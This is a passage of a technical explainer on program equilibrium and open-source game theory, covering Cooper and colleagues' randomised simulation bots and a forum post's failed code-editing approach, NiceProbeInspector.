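With three players, each program has two others to run. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one if ε is less than 1/2, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one smaller than ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating the others. Otherwise it runs all the programs on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program therefore has a smaller count than the program running it, so the process has to end.

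The programs can now also respond to a whole history of simulated moves, as in a repeated game, whereas ϵGroundedFairBot responds only to the last move. Cooper and colleagues prove that this makes a wide range of outcomes possible. If some combination of actions, possibly random and coordinated, gives every player a higher payoff than the others could hold them to, then some program equilibrium has the same payoffs.

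Without shared random numbers, this isn't always possible. In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each, but no equilibrium of programs that only simulate each other can guarantee this outcome. A pirate can defect at random in a way that the others detect in only some of their simulations, and without shared randomness the others can't coordinate their punishment. The problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since a player always loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other player cooperates.

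These more general programs can take far too long to run because each simulated program runs its own simulations, which at least doubles the work with every level. If ε is 0.1, the programs need another level with probability 0.9, so the average work added per level grows by a factor of at least 1.8. The programs finish with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite. Cooper and colleagues show that storing results solves this, because most of the simulations are duplicates. For two players and ε = 0.1, about 18 different simulations are enough on average.

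Storing results doesn't help against an opponent that never finishes. Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs also finish against many other kinds of program that meet certain conditions, such as making a finite number of simulations. A designer who can't assume that opponents meet these conditions needs a time limit and a default action for when time runs out. An opponent that is too slow then gets the default action, as does one whose proof doesn't fit DUPOC's budget.

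### Editing the opponent's code

The 2026 forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* proposes a way to avoid both long chains of simulations and difficult proofs. The goal was a program that cooperates with every "nice" opponent, meaning any opponent that cooperates if it believes the program will cooperate with it.

Testing the opponent against CooperateBot isn't enough, because an opponent that can read CooperateBot's code can recognise the test and cooperate only then. The author's program, NiceProbeInspector, instead edits the opponent's code. Wherever the opponent runs the other player's program against itself, NiceProbeInspector replaces that step with C. It then checks whether the edited code can still defect. In ϵGroundedFairBot, the edit changes the last two lines into `return C`. This removes the circular part, in which each program's action depends on the other's,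 so a simple analysis can confirm that both branches now cooperate.

An earlier version of NiceProbeInspector replaced every simulation of itself with C, including simulations against a third program. An opponent could cheat this version by cooperating only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. This opponent seems to cooperate after the edit, but it defects in the real match because NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot. After finding this flaw, the author changed the edit to replace only simulations of the match between the two players.

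The edit also requires a restricted language. An opponent could run the other player's program under a new name, and NiceProbeInspector wouldn't recognise the step it has to replace. The author concludes that the rules would have to forbid opponents from aliasing, copying or rebinding the other player's program (rebinding means making an existing name refer to something else). Aliasing causes trouble for ordinary provers too, but here an opponent could use it deliberately.

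Even with these restrictions, two copies of NiceProbeInspector defect against each other. Neither contains a simulation of the match, so there is nothing to replace, and the analysis can't determine what the code will do. The author also considered replacing steps in which a program edits its opponent and then analyses the result. But a cheating program could then edit its opponent to always defect, analyse that version, and rely on the replacement to make the cheating program look nice.

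NiceProbeInspector can also lose to an opponent that isn't designed to exploit it. The post describes BudgetBot, which runs the other program for at most one second, copies its action if it finishes, and otherwise defects. NiceProbeInspector replaces BudgetBot's simulation with C and correctly concludes that BudgetBot is nice, so it cooperates. But in the real match, BudgetBot has to run NiceProbeInspector's whole analysis. If this takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects, and NiceProbeInspector's designer gets −1.

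The author doesn't think further patches would solve either problem. A reader suggested giving each program a fixed number of computation steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it simulates. This would guarantee that every match ends, but a program that ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion would still need a default action.
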